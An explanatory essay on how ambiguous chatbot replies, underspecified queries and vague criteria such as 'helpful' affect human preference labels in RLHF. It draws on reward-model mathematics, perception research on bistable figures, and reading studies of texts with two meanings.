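# Do raters settle on one reading of an ambiguous AI response, and can their preference labels be trusted?

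## Ambiguous model responses and how judgements of them become labels

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human opinion. A rater, often called an "annotator" in research papers, is a person whom the developer pays or asks to judge model responses. The rater reads two responses to the same request and records which one is better. Developers use thousands of these records to train a second model to score responses roughly as the raters would, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It assumes that a rater's choice reveals what the rater thinks of the responses. But some responses can be read in more than one way, and the reading a rater adopts may determine which response they prefer.

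In PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot conversations with people's scores for the replies, a user asked whether Kanye is a good role model. One model answered that it had no strong opinion, and that assessing someone's character requires a careful look at their statements and actions over time. The same rater gave this reply 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether ratings reflect real preferences, see two defensible readings of the reply, as appropriately balanced, which deserves a high score, or as evasive, which deserves a low one. They suspect that the rater read it differently each time, but they had only the scores to go on, and a lapse of attention could have produced the same two numbers.

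The rater in this case scored a single reply, whereas most training data consist of choices between two. Ambiguity can affect those choices too, even when no rater has misread anything. If the neutral reply were paired with one that weighs the musician's conduct and ends with a verdict, a rater who saw the neutral reply as balanced would probably prefer it, and one who saw it as evasive would probably prefer the reply with the verdict.

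### Where the ambiguity comes from

Sometimes the ambiguity starts with the user's query. "Is Kanye a good role model?" doesn't specify for whom (a teenager, a record producer) or in what respect (music, business, conduct). Researchers call a request underspecified when it omits information needed to decide which answer is best, and such requests are not rare. A rater judging the answers fills the gap with a guess about the user, usually without writing the guess down.

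A clear query can still get an ambiguous response. Ghafouri and colleagues give a second case from PRISM, in which a user discussing slavery asked the model whether it wanted to change the topic, and the model said yes. A reader could take this as tact about a sensitive subject or as avoidance of an important one. Knowing more about the user would help only a little, because the doubt is about the purpose of the reply.

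The rating criterion is a third source of ambiguity. Developers commonly ask raters which response is more "helpful", but Ghafouri and colleagues observe that this word may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Two raters can therefore agree completely about what a reply says and still choose differently because they interpret "helpful" differently.

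Distinguishing ambiguity in the query, the response and the criterion is useful because the remedies differ. A developer can fix an underspecified query by telling raters who the user is, and a vague criterion by rewriting the instructions. The response may still be ambiguous after both changes. The Kanye exchange has all three problems, so we can't tell from the two scores which of them affected the ratings.

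### From a judgement to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025; latest version November 2026), describes the standard procedure for collecting preference labels. The developer collects requests and has a model write two or more responses to each. Ideally this is the model being trained or a closely related one, because models phrase things differently. The rater sees the request, the responses and a set of instructions. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book, Lambert cites one of the few public examples of such instructions, which OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They explain how to rank responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are.

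The rater then marks a scale. A five-point version runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points with no middle, so every rater had to lean towards one response. The developer normally reduces the mark to a binary preference label, which records the response the rater judged better as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". This discards the strength of the preference, and the form never recorded how the rater interpreted the responses. Lambert notes that "chosen" only means better than the other response shown, so both may be wrong.

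The labels then train the reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to request $x$. To connect scores with choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

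The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large lead for A gives a value close to 1. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all the labels, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

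$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the neutral Kanye reply 1.2 and the reply with a verdict 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that raters will choose the neutral reply 69% of the time. If the next rater chooses it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater chooses the verdict, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training narrows the gap a little more than twice as strongly. If seven of ten labels for this pair favor the neutral reply, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.7, which requires a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, regardless of why the raters disagreed.

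*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences and adds that the score represents whatever aspects of the response the rater actually used. Lambert lists honesty, tone, length, the rater's culture, the interface, and whatever the framing of the comparison nudged the rater toward among the factors combined in that single score.

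In the last stage, the chatbot writes responses to a large set of requests and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the chatbot toward responses that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior. Raters never see most of these responses. If they mostly read neutral replies as balanced, the chatbot will learn to give more of them, including to users who would find them evasive.

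### Human labels beside AI judges and automatic checks

Human choices are now one of several training signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training with faulty rewards, distinguishes human feedback from verifiable rewards and rubric rewards. Verifiable rewards are used where a program can check the answer, as with most mathematics and code, while rubric rewards come from an AI judge that scores a response against a list of written criteria.

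NVIDIA's report on its latest open models, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes how the company trained several specialist "teacher" models for the larger model, Super, and then merged their skills into one. The reasoning teacher learned mathematics and science from an AI judge that checked its answers, and coding from tests that ran its code. NVIDIA trained the conversation teacher with RLHF, using data that included newly collected preferences. Anthropic also still uses human choices, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks that paid crowd workers do to help improve its models.

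Developers have not disclosed how much the newest models rely on human labels, and Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI preference data is unknown. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. Developers therefore have a financial reason to use AI judges wherever these do well enough, and they use automatic checks where an answer is plainly right or wrong. Human raters are probably left with a lot of open-ended conversation, advice and questions of tone, where a response can most easily be read in two ways.

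Some developers now use a generative reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring and ranking them, as in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Such a model may be trained without the Bradley–Terry loss, but it still depends on labels. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained one to match the rankings and helpfulness scores in a dataset that includes a large collection of human preferences.

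Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI-generated preferences have little noise and more bias. Ambiguous responses cast doubt on the claim about human data. If each rater picked a reading at random, the result would be noise, and more labels would average it out. But if the instructions steer most raters to the same reading, the labels will be biased toward it, and collecting more of them won't remove the bias.

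### Repeatable labels and correct labels

Developers who want to check their labels usually measure agreement. Within-rater agreement is how often one rater gives the same item the same label on two occasions, and between-rater agreement is how often two raters give it the same label. Agreement is separate from validity, which is whether a label measures what it is supposed to measure.

A label can be repeatable and still wrong. Suppose a developer wants "helpful" to mean "leaves an anxious user better able to cope", but a rater takes it to mean "gets to the practical steps fastest". The rater judges 100 pairs of replies to people who are panicking about a presentation the next day. The two meanings lead to the same choice in 60 pairs and to opposite choices in the other 40. A month later, the rater judges the same pairs again and makes the same choices. Within-rater agreement is 100%, yet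 40 of the labels are wrong by the developer's standard. If a second rater understands "helpful" the same way as the first and makes the same choices, between-rater agreement is also 100%.

Ghafouri and colleagues likewise argue that consistency checks will never find raters who consistently interpret a criterion differently than the developer intended. Finding them requires other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the task or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

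Low agreement, however, limits how accurate labels can be. When a pair has one right answer and a rater chooses differently on two occasions, one of the two labels must be wrong. A rater who reverses 30% of their choices on such pairs can therefore be right at most 85% of the time, averaged over both sessions. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy. The upper limit applies only if there is one right answer, and for the Kanye reply, each choice may be right under its own reading.

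### Four questions

Whether labels for ambiguous responses can be trusted depends on how raters get from reading a response to choosing a label. No published study appears to have followed raters of model responses through that whole process, but experimenters can divide it into four questions and test each separately. There is at least some evidence on each question, some from raters and some from research on vision and reading.

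1. Does a rater hold one reading at a time? A rater might see both sides of the Kanye reply and give it a middling mark, or might adopt one reading and mark accordingly. In the second case the marks would fall into two clusters, one for each reading, with little in between. Psychologists call a picture that flips between two appearances bistable, and the word also suits a judgement of this kind.

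2. Is the rater aware of the other reading? A rater who notices it can choose a tie, leave a comment or ask what the developer wants. One who does not notice has no reason to hesitate, and a confident mark then says little about whether the response was clear. An experimenter can test this by asking, after the choice, what else the response might have meant.

3. Does the frame select the reading? The frame is whatever surrounds the item and can steer its interpretation: the instructions, the wording of the question, any stated context about the user, the items that came before. To test its effect, one keeps the two responses fixed, changes only the frame, and counts framing flips, the cases in which the preferred response changes.

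4. Does the reading persist? A rater who meets the same pair again next week might interpret it afresh or fall back on the earlier interpretation. Persistence of this sort raises within-rater agreement and does nothing for validity.

Raters might settle on one reading of an ambiguous response and still give labels that can't be trusted. If they hold one reading at a time but pick it more or less at random on each occasion, repeated ratings would reveal the problem as low within-rater agreement. But if the frame determines the reading and the reading then persists, within-rater agreement would be high, and the developer would have to change the frame to discover the problem.

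## What ambiguous figures show about settling on one reading

Whether people hold one reading at a time is easier to study with pictures than with chatbot replies, because a picture can have exactly two appearances and viewers can press a button to report which one they see. The best-known example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube with no shading or perspective. Nothing in the drawing indicates which of its two large squares is the front face, so a viewer can see the cube from above or from below, but only one way at a time. Psychologists call each appearance a percept and a switch between them a reversal. The drawing fits both percepts equally well, but *A different view on the Necker cube* (Kornmeier, Wörner and colleagues, 2017) notes that viewers usually favor the view from above.

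Viewers sometimes settle on one reading of an ambiguous figure and stay with it. Whether they do depends on how long they keep looking, what they know about the figure, and whether the figure disappears and comes back.

### Informed viewers who keep looking

People who know both percepts and look continuously don't settle on one. Stetza and Kayser (2026), in *Spontaneous perceptual reversals are accompanied by systematic changes in pupil size*, first showed students shaded versions of the Necker cube in which the front face was obvious. The students then watched the plain cube for 24 periods of 75 seconds and pressed a key at every reversal. A percept lasted 3.96 seconds on average. One percept lasted longer than the other (4.73 seconds against 3.16), so favoring one didn't stop the students from seeing the other.

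Individuals reported from fewer than 60 reversals in the half hour to more than 1,200. The averages come from 20 people and exclude the seven who came closest to settling, each of whom reported fewer than 120 reversals.

A rater who behaved like these students would alternate between seeing the neutral reply about Kanye as balanced and as evasive while deciding. The label would depend on which reading the rater had in mind when they clicked. But the students knew beforehand about both ways of seeing the figures, and raters usually aren't told that a reply has two readings.

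### Viewers who don't know there is a second percept

In 1977, Girgus, Rock and Egatz tested people without that warning, using a procedure described in *Satiation or availability?* (Horlitz and O'Leary, 1993). Viewers looked at figures such as Rubin's vase, which can also be seen as two faces in profile, and said what they saw each time the experimenter tapped a pencil, every five seconds. Among the uninformed viewers, 50% had reversed the figures after one minute and 65% after three. The experimenters then explained the figures and showed viewers both ways of seeing them, and everyone reversed within 30 seconds. *We Don't Need to Know What We See* (Zhang, 2022), a thesis that reviews the same experiments, gives a lower figure for informed viewers, 80% or more within 30 seconds, which is still well above the rate for uninformed viewers.

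Rock and Mitchener found an even larger difference in 1992. According to Zhang, most of their viewers reported no reversal while looking at an ambiguous drawing for 30 seconds. Once they knew about the alternative readings, their perception reversed every four or five seconds.

Both experiments have weaknesses that could bias the results in opposite directions. The same people saw the figures first without the explanation and then with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, which would exaggerate the effect of knowledge. But asking people every five seconds what they see in an unchanging drawing hints that the answer might change, and Girgus and colleagues had also prepared their viewers for figures that could be described in more than one way. A later study, *Children struggle beyond preschool-age in a continuous version of the ambiguous figures task*, therefore treats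 the 50% result as the rate for people who know that a figure is ambiguous but not what else it could be. It reports that adults given no information rarely reverse.

Some adults who reverse a figure without being told it is ambiguous may have seen such figures before. Doherty and Wimmer's *Children's understanding of ambiguous figures* describes an attempt to avoid this problem by testing preschoolers, who are unlikely to have seen any. None of the uninformed children reported a reversal in 60 seconds. But young children often fail to reverse even after someone has shown them both percepts, so their age explains part of the result.

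Later experiments with adults found a smaller effect of knowledge. In *Seeing reversals in ambiguous images* (2014), Kosegarten and Kose avoided the practice problem by randomly assigning 190 people to an informed or an uninformed group. Each person saw six ambiguous images and six ordinary ones. The informed group was significantly more likely to see reversals, but for most of the ambiguous images, some uninformed people saw them too. Knowing about the ambiguity also didn't guarantee seeing all six images reverse.

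Zhang removed the hint. Participants watched an animation of dots on a transparent sphere, which can appear to rotate in either direction because nothing shows which dots are in front. They reported which quarter of the screen the front dots were moving toward. The sphere also tilted slowly, which changed the answer from time to time even if the perceived rotation never reversed, so the task made sense to people who didn't know it could. All 472 students who remained after exclusions experienced at least one reversal, and 97.4% of the uninformed group did so within 30 seconds. The uninformed group averaged 32.9 reversals in three minutes, against 39.9 for the informed group. A randomly chosen informed student would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen uninformed one only about 58% of the time.

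More than half of the uninformed students said afterwards that they had thought the display was ambiguous, which weakens the comparison. But the 94 who said they had not thought so still averaged 28.8 reversals.

When people aren't warned that a figure is ambiguous, many see only one reading of a vase or an outline drawing, but hardly anyone sees only one reading of a rotating sphere. Zhang suggests that viewers see both of the sphere's percepts without trying, whereas they may have to search for the second object in a drawing. With one of the older figures, an outline that can be a chef or a dog, viewers have to do some mental rotation before either is convincing. If that explanation is right, an ambiguous chatbot reply is probably more like the drawing, since a reader has to think of "evasive" as a description before the reply can seem evasive.

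Even viewers who switch between readings may not realize that the figure is ambiguous. In *Rapid Perceptual Switching of a Reversible Biological Figure*, 17 people watched an ambiguous walking figure after the experimenters told them, falsely, that it would change direction at random. Some reported several hundred changes in ten minutes, and most were surprised to learn afterwards that the walker had never changed direction. A rater could likewise switch readings of an ambiguous reply and think they had noticed something new in it.

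What a viewer sees first can also depend on what they saw just before. Horlitz and O'Leary describe an earlier experiment by Horlitz in which people studied an unambiguous version of a figure and then saw the ambiguous version for one second. Uninformed viewers tended to see the version they had just studied. People who knew both readings and had practiced switching between them were more likely to report the other one. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for two of the three kinds of figure, but not for the third, which includes the Necker cube. This is the closest result in vision research to a framing effect on raters.

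### Figures that disappear and come back

Outside the laboratory, people rarely view something continuously. They look away and look back, and perception can then become much more stable. In *Stable perception of visually ambiguous patterns* (2002), Leopold, Wilke and colleagues showed people an ambiguous rotating sphere for three seconds at a time, separated by five seconds of blank screen. Perception stabilized in 22 of the 23 people tested. Some saw no reversal in a ten-minute session, and across the experiments reversals were roughly a hundred times rarer than with continuous viewing. The shorter viewing time couldn't explain a drop that large. The Necker cube and two other figures gave similar results.

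A percept became likely to return at the next showing only once viewers had seen it without interruption for at least two seconds before the screen went blank. It then survived blanks of up to 40 seconds with no apparent decline, but it didn't last indefinitely. Several viewers saw one direction of rotation for minutes and then the other for minutes, so a fixed personal preference can't explain the stability. In interviews after the sessions, more than 80% of the participants did not know that the changes they had seen were entirely subjective.

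A percept of an ambiguous pattern can persist even when other patterns are shown between its appearances, as Maier, Wilke and colleagues (2003) found in *Perception of temporally interleaved ambiguous patterns*. At least three ambiguous patterns could alternate on the screen while viewers kept a stable percept of each. When the percept of one pattern reversed, that of another sometimes reversed with it, depending on how similar the two patterns were in structure.

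Not every study has found this stability. *How intermittent presentation affects conscious perceptual reversals of ambiguous figures* (2013) found that reversals became more frequent when the figure was taken away and brought back. Gap length matters in some experiments. *Reconstructing a disambiguation sequence that forms perceptual memory of multistable displays* summarizes evidence that gaps of less than about half a second favor the same percept, while gaps of half a second to one second favor the opposite one. But the 2013 experiment used gaps of one to five seconds and found no difference between them, so gap length doesn't seem to resolve the conflict. Stabilization is the better-supported result because several teams have found it with several kinds of figure, though the timing of each showing evidently matters.

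The usual explanation is perceptual memory. Seeing a figure one way leaves a trace in the visual system that makes the same percept more likely next time, and the viewer doesn't have to recall anything. Brascamp, Knapen and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Timescale Perceptual History Resolves Visual Ambiguity*, investigated how far back the trace reaches. They showed an ambiguous figure on and off until a viewer had reported the same percept eight times in a row. They left it on screen until perception reversed, then went back to showing it on and off.

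Perceptual memory held more than the latest percept. Viewers returned to the percept that had dominated before the reversal more often than chance, and this advantage was greater the longer they had seen it before the reversal. The most recent percept also had an influence, but this faded within about ten seconds, after which viewers drifted back to the older one. The older percept's advantage disappeared after around four reversals, or roughly a minute of continuous viewing in one person's data. After longer continuous viewing, *Perceptual memory drives learning of retinotopic biases for bistable stimuli* found no sign of the longer history and a clear influence of the final percept.

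Brascamp and colleagues reproduced their results with a model in which two groups of neurons, one for each percept, compete whenever the figure appears. While one percept dominates, the sensitivity of its neurons gradually changes, and some of that change outlasts the figure and helps the same group win the next time. The model matched the data only when it included both quickly and slowly fading changes. On this account, the visual system selects a percept anew each time the figure returns, rather than holding on to one while the screen is blank, and earlier selections affect the odds.

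Engineers and physicists call it hysteresis when the same input produces different results depending on what came before. For example, a drawing might change gradually from an obvious duck into an obvious rabbit. With hysteresis, people who start at either end go on seeing the animal they saw first until past the halfway point, so two people who start at opposite ends see different animals in the same middle drawing.

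These experiments are better evidence of how the memory works than of how common stability is. Brascamp and colleagues adjusted the timing for each person until a full minute passed without a reversal, and they left out three people who strongly preferred one percept.

### How far a rater resembles a viewer

Raters usually aren't told that a reply is ambiguous, and they look at each pair of replies once. If a pair comes back, it appears among other items. Raters are therefore more like uninformed viewers of static drawings than like the students who stared at the Necker cube for half an hour, and the on-and-off experiments are the closest to repeated rating. If raters behaved like those viewers, many would judge a pair without noticing the second reading, an earlier item in the batch could influence which reading they saw first, and they would often see that same reading when the pair came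 back. Two careful raters might then disagree only because they had seen the items in a different order.

However, the traces in these experiments lasted seconds or minutes, while a developer measuring within-rater agreement may wait days or weeks before repeating an item. A rater who gives the same label after a month might remember the pair or have a settled idea of what "helpful" means, but neither is the kind of perceptual memory that Brascamp and colleagues modeled.

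Judging prose also differs from seeing depth in a line drawing because it involves deliberate reasoning. A rater can reread a sentence, consider what the user probably wanted, conclude that a reply is balanced in tone but evasive in substance, and give it a middling score. Viewers can't see a Necker cube as partly from above and partly from below. Readers may also overlook a second meaning in a text, but evidence for that would have to come from studies of reading.

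Results don't transfer reliably even from one ambiguous figure to another. Zhang notes that people who reverse quickly on one rotating figure tend to do so on others, but their rates on rotating and static figures are often only weakly related or unrelated. A person's reversal rate on a rotating sphere may not predict their rate on a drawing of a cube, so it is unlikely to predict how they will judge a paragraph.

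## How readers settle on one meaning of an ambiguous text

Psychologists have also studied ambiguity with short texts that make sense in two ways from beginning to end. Reading such a text is much closer to a rater's work than watching a cube. In *Frameworks for Comprehending Discourse*, Anderson, Reynolds and colleagues (1976) tested whether people with different backgrounds would find different meanings in the same passage when nothing else in the experiment favored either meaning.

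### The prisoner and the wrestler

One passage of about 145 words follows a man called Rocky, who gets up from a mat and plans his escape. It includes the phrases "the charge against him had been weak" and "the lock that held him was strong". Most people in a pilot study thought Rocky was a convict planning a prison break. But he could also be a wrestler trying to escape an opponent's hold, since a charge can be a physical attack and a lock can be a grip.

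In the other passage, four friends meet at Karen's house on a Saturday night. Pilot readers usually thought the friends were there to play cards, but the passage can also be read as a woodwind group rehearsing. In that case, Karen's recorder is an instrument rather than a recording machine, and "Mike noticed Pat's hand and the many diamonds" is about jewelry.

Thirty participants were students planning careers in music education. The other 30 came from weight-lifting classes, and the researchers expected them to know something about wrestling. Each student read one passage for a minute and a half, spent six minutes on a vocabulary test, and then wrote down what they remembered of the passage. They then did the same with the other passage.

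The students then answered ten multiple-choice questions on each passage. Every question had two correct answers, one for each meaning, and two wrong ones. One question was how Rocky had been punished for his aggressiveness. "He had been arrested and imprisoned" was correct if Rocky was a convict, and "His opponent had been given points" was correct if he was a wrestler. The scores below are the average proportion of questions for which students chose the answer that was correct for the less common meaning, which was wrestling for the first passage and music for the second.

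| Passage | Weight-lifting students | Music students |
|---|---|---|
| Prison or wrestling (scored for wrestling) | .64 | .28 |
| Cards or music (scored for music) | .29 | .71 |

The music students tended to read the texts as being about a prisoner and a rehearsal, while the weight lifters tended to read them as being about a wrestler and a card game. Neither group understood less than the other. When the researchers counted an answer as correct if it fit either meaning, background made no difference, and the two groups recalled similar amounts.

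### Two clusters with little in between

A group's average can't show whether individual readers settled on one meaning. An average of one half could come from people who all mixed the two meanings, or from a group in which half chose one meaning and half chose the other. Anderson and colleagues therefore calculated, for each student and passage, the share of correct answers that fitted the less common meaning. Most of these shares were close to 0 or 1, so their distribution was U-shaped. The pattern held for each passage and each group separately.

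Suppose instead that every student had kept both meanings in mind and tossed a coin on each question to choose between the two correct answers. About 66% of students would then have given between four and six of their ten answers to each meaning, and only about 2% would have given nine or ten to the same one. The graph would have a hump in the middle, rather than the U-shape we would expect if the students' judgements were bistable.

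The U-shape doesn't show when the students settled on a meaning. Someone with only a vague idea of the passage might have picked the prison answer on the first question and then made the other answers match. The written recalls make this less likely. Students wrote them before answering the questions, and some revealed their interpretation, for instance by writing that Rocky sat in his cell. Of these phrases, 92.4% agreed with the meaning the student's later answers favored.

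However, nearly a third of the recalls contained no clear sign of either meaning. Anderson and colleagues drew a lesson from this for teachers, who may treat an odd essay answer as a mistake when the student has a different view of the whole subject. If people can retell a whole passage without revealing what they thought it was about, a developer has little chance of working out a rater's reading from a preference label, which records only a choice between A and B.

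### How many noticed the other meaning

At the end, the researchers asked the students whether they had been aware of another interpretation, what it was, and when they had thought of it. Averaged over the two passages, 62% said that no other interpretation had ever occurred to them. Another 20% had thought of one only during the multiple-choice test or the final questionnaire. Fewer than 20% had noticed one while reading, and the figure is only 23% even with people who couldn't sensibly describe the second meaning included.

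The 62% is the most striking of these numbers because the students had by then answered ten questions on each passage, and every question had offered an answer that was correct under the other meaning. Most of them presumably dismissed these answers as wrong. Like uninformed viewers of an ambiguous drawing, they had no particular reason to look for another meaning.

These figures rely on self-reports, and some students might have forgotten an alternative that crossed their mind briefly. Anderson and colleagues defended self-reports by saying that anyone who talks to participants will be persuaded that they can describe their own thinking, which is a weak argument. But asking about "another interpretation" also hints that there was one, which could have led some students to claim they had noticed it. Fewer than a fifth of readers reported noticing an alternative, so many others would have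 to have forgotten one for the true share to be a majority.

The effect of background is less certain. All the music students were women and all the weight lifters were men, so sex could explain part of the difference that the researchers attributed to knowledge and interests. A second sample of sixty psychology students, not selected for any special interest, gives the researchers' explanation a little more support. These students read the cards passage and answered questions about their lives and hobbies. Their answers predicted their interpretation with a correlation of .53, which accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in scores.

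Each student read each passage only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same person would have found the same meaning a week later. The passages are also more extreme than most chatbot replies, because Anderson and colleagues wrote them to have starkly different meanings. They expected the differences between real points of view, such as classical and Keynesian economics, to be much subtler.

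The neutral reply about Kanye is one of these subtler cases. Raters can easily judge a reply to be somewhat evasive, whereas Rocky is either in prison or not, so ratings of such replies may form less distinct clusters than the students' answers did.

### Giving readers a frame in advance

Anderson and colleagues adapted their method from earlier work by Schallert, a member of their team. Schallert had also written passages with two meanings, but gave each passage a title that favored one meaning. Readers' answers to multiple-choice questions showed that the title strongly influenced which meaning they adopted. Lorch (1993) summarizes several experiments on texts with two competing topics and notes that people recall more about whichever topic the title or first sentence emphasizes. The name of a rating task or the category heading above a conversation could plausibly influence raters in the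 same way.

Yeshurun, Swanson and Simony (2017), in *Same Story, Different Story*, used a longer frame and a much longer text. Their results come from brain scans of 40 people as they listened to an adapted J. D. Salinger story lasting eleven and a half minutes. In the story, Arthur has come home from a party without his wife, Joanie, and phones his friend Lee because he is worried about where she is. Lee is in bed with a woman the story doesn't identify. Before the story began, the researchers told half the listeners that the woman was Joanie and that she and Lee had been having an affair for over a year. They told the other half that Arthur was paranoid and that the woman was Lee's girlfriend, Rose.

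Afterwards, the two groups correctly answered 93.9% and 93.5% of the questions that didn't depend on the briefing. They differed on 12 questions that required interpretation, such as why Lee didn't want Arthur to come over. Listeners who had been told of the affair gave answers consistent with it 80.8% of the time, such as that Lee didn't want Arthur to find his wife there. Those who had been told that Arthur was paranoid gave answers consistent with that 73.8% of the time, such as that Lee was desperate to go to sleep.

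Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the briefings supplied facts that the story leaves out, and listeners could have answered some of the questions from the briefing alone. The brain recordings help because they were made while the story was playing. Yeshurun and colleagues compared the two groups' average activity over the whole story in each small volume of the brain. They found no systematic difference in the auditory cortex, which processes sound, but did find differences in many other regions, including several that people use when they think about what others believe and feel.

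In 72% of the volumes where the groups differed, a statistical classifier could identify which briefing a listener had received. Its accuracy ranged from 66% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the volumes using data from the same 40 people. They still suggest that the groups understood the story differently as they listened. They don't show whether any listener considered the other reading.

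Chen, Zada and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these recordings in *Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension* and described the briefings' effect as subtle. Several recurring patterns of brain activity appeared in both groups, but the briefing affected how features of the story, such as which character was speaking, changed the likelihood of each pattern.

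Chen and colleagues also played the story to 122 people online after giving them the same briefings, and asked them to press a key whenever they heard evidence for the interpretation in their briefing. Both groups found such evidence in the same recording, and their key presses peaked at particular moments. Because the task told people to look for only one side, the results don't show what they would have noticed otherwise. But the task resembles that of a rater whose instructions ask only whether a reply is evasive.

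A less direct attempt to steer listeners had no reliable effect. Mennen, Nastase and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time neurofeedback to alter interpretations of a naturalistic narrative*, told 20 people about both interpretations of the Salinger story and said they were equally likely. A computer randomly assigned each person one interpretation without revealing which. They then listened to the story up to four times in a scanner, earning small payments when their brain activity resembled that of earlier listeners who had been briefed on the assigned interpretation.

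On average, the payments didn't change which interpretation people adopted. People whose brain activity the software classified more accurately were more likely to adopt the assigned interpretation, but Mennen and colleagues acknowledge that they would need further control conditions to show that the feedback caused this.

Their pilot data also suggest that the story itself encourages one interpretation over the other in places. When listeners were free to form their own interpretations, their brain activity at many points leaned strongly towards one of the two, regardless of which one the computer had assigned. A frame may therefore have more influence when it matches the text's leaning than when it opposes it.

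### When new information changes the reading

Readers don't always keep their first interpretation. Anderson and colleagues expected readers to change theirs when the text became hard to reconcile with it, as in a short story with a surprise ending. In *Neural representations of naturalistic events are updated as our understanding of the past changes*, Zadbood, Nastase and colleagues (2022) studied such a surprise using *The Sixth Sense*, a film about a psychologist who treats a boy who claims to see ghosts. The final scene reveals that the psychologist has been a ghost throughout.

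One group of viewers saw the twist at the end of a shortened version of the film, a second learned it before the film began, and a third never learned it. Everyone then described the scenes from memory. Judges scored the descriptions from 1 (treating the psychologist purely as a living doctor) to 5 (treating him purely as a ghost). The analysis focused on seven scenes whose meaning depends heavily on the twist. The group that saw the twist at the end averaged 3.16, compared with 2.72 for those who knew it in advance and 1.65 for those who never learned it.

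Of the 19 people who had seen the revelation at the end, 14 scored above 2. The other five mostly kept describing a living doctor, even though the researchers had asked all 19 to take the revelation into account.

Most people in this group mentioned both interpretations, explaining what they had thought at first and what they now knew. Some viewers who had known the secret from the start did too. Unlike viewers of a Necker cube, people who know both meanings of a story can evidently consider them together. Most of Anderson and colleagues' students may therefore have settled on one meaning because they never thought of the other, rather than because they couldn't keep both in mind. If so, a rater who notices both readings of a reply should be able to report them.

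New information doesn't always lead people to revise their earlier judgments. *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?* (Mann and Ferguson, 2015) studied implicit evaluations, which are quick reactions to a person that psychologists measure indirectly. Across seven experiments, participants fully reversed their evaluation of a stranger after reinterpreting what they had learned earlier. A summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Can we undo our first impressions*, notes that revision was considerably weaker when the new details didn't prompt a reinterpretation or participants didn't report one. A later review, *When and How Implicit First Impressions Can Be Updated*, finds that people also revise these impressions when new information is believable or highly revealing about the person.

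The first interpretation can also continue to affect people after they revise it. In two experiments in *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors* (Korkmaz and Ferguson, 2022), participants learned that someone had harmed one person to save another. Their implicit evaluations of the person who caused the harm reversed, but they still associated that person with threat.

*Knowledge revision processes during reading* describes one theory of how readers update their knowledge, in which people never completely erase what they have learned. To revise it, they must have the old and new information in mind together and connect the two, and the new information must then become more active in memory than the old. However, *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed results on whether a negative claim about someone continues to affect people's impressions after it is retracted. If the theory is right, a developer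 who clarifies the instructions halfway through a batch may find that some raters keep reading replies in the old way.

The experiment most similar to repeated rating is in *Narrative "twist" shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features* (Sava-Segal, Grall and Finn, 2026), where 36 people listened to the same audio story twice in a row. At first the story seems to be about Steve, a bad-tempered man shopping for a dress, and Lucy, a friendly but pushy shopkeeper. Halfway through, listeners discover that Steve is trying to survive an apocalypse and that Lucy is a robot who is undermining him. During both hearings, participants used a slider to show how positive or negative their impression of Lucy was.

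Between the two hearings, ratings changed more for the part of the story before the twist than for the part after it. Reinterpretation would explain this, because listeners knew the truth about Lucy before the twist only on the second hearing, but knew it after the twist both times. Brain activity also changed more for the part before the twist. The ratings are weaker evidence than the brain activity, because people used the slider less consistently the second time, and two didn't move it at all.

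The recording was the same both times, and the listeners had a good reason to rate Lucy differently. A developer measuring within-rater agreement here would count the changes as inconsistency, even though the second ratings were better informed.

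## A model of a preference label when a response has two readings

If a frame changes which reading raters adopt, it could also change which response they prefer. A small model shows how large that effect could be and what a developer would see in the labels. All its numbers are hypothetical, so it shows what follows from its assumptions, not how real raters behave.

### One pair of replies under two headings

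Let response A be the neutral reply about Kanye and response B the reply that ends with a verdict. A rater reads A either as balanced (reading 1) or as evasive (reading 2). The probability of reading 1 is $q$, and it depends on the frame. A rater who finds A balanced chooses it with probability 0.95, and one who finds it evasive chooses it with probability 0.10. These probabilities aren't 1 and 0 because raters sometimes click the wrong button or care about something else, such as length. The overall chance that a rater chooses A is therefore

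$$P(A) = 0.95q + 0.10(1-q)$$

Suppose the rating form shows a category heading above each conversation. Under the heading "Sensitive topics", 80% of raters read A as balanced, so $q$ is 0.8 and $P(A)$ is 0.76 + 0.02, or 0.78. Under the heading "Requests for an opinion", only 30% do, so $P(A)$ is 0.285 + 0.07, or 0.355. Most raters prefer A under the first heading and B under the second, although the replies are the same and the raters' values, such as wanting balance and disliking evasion, haven't changed.

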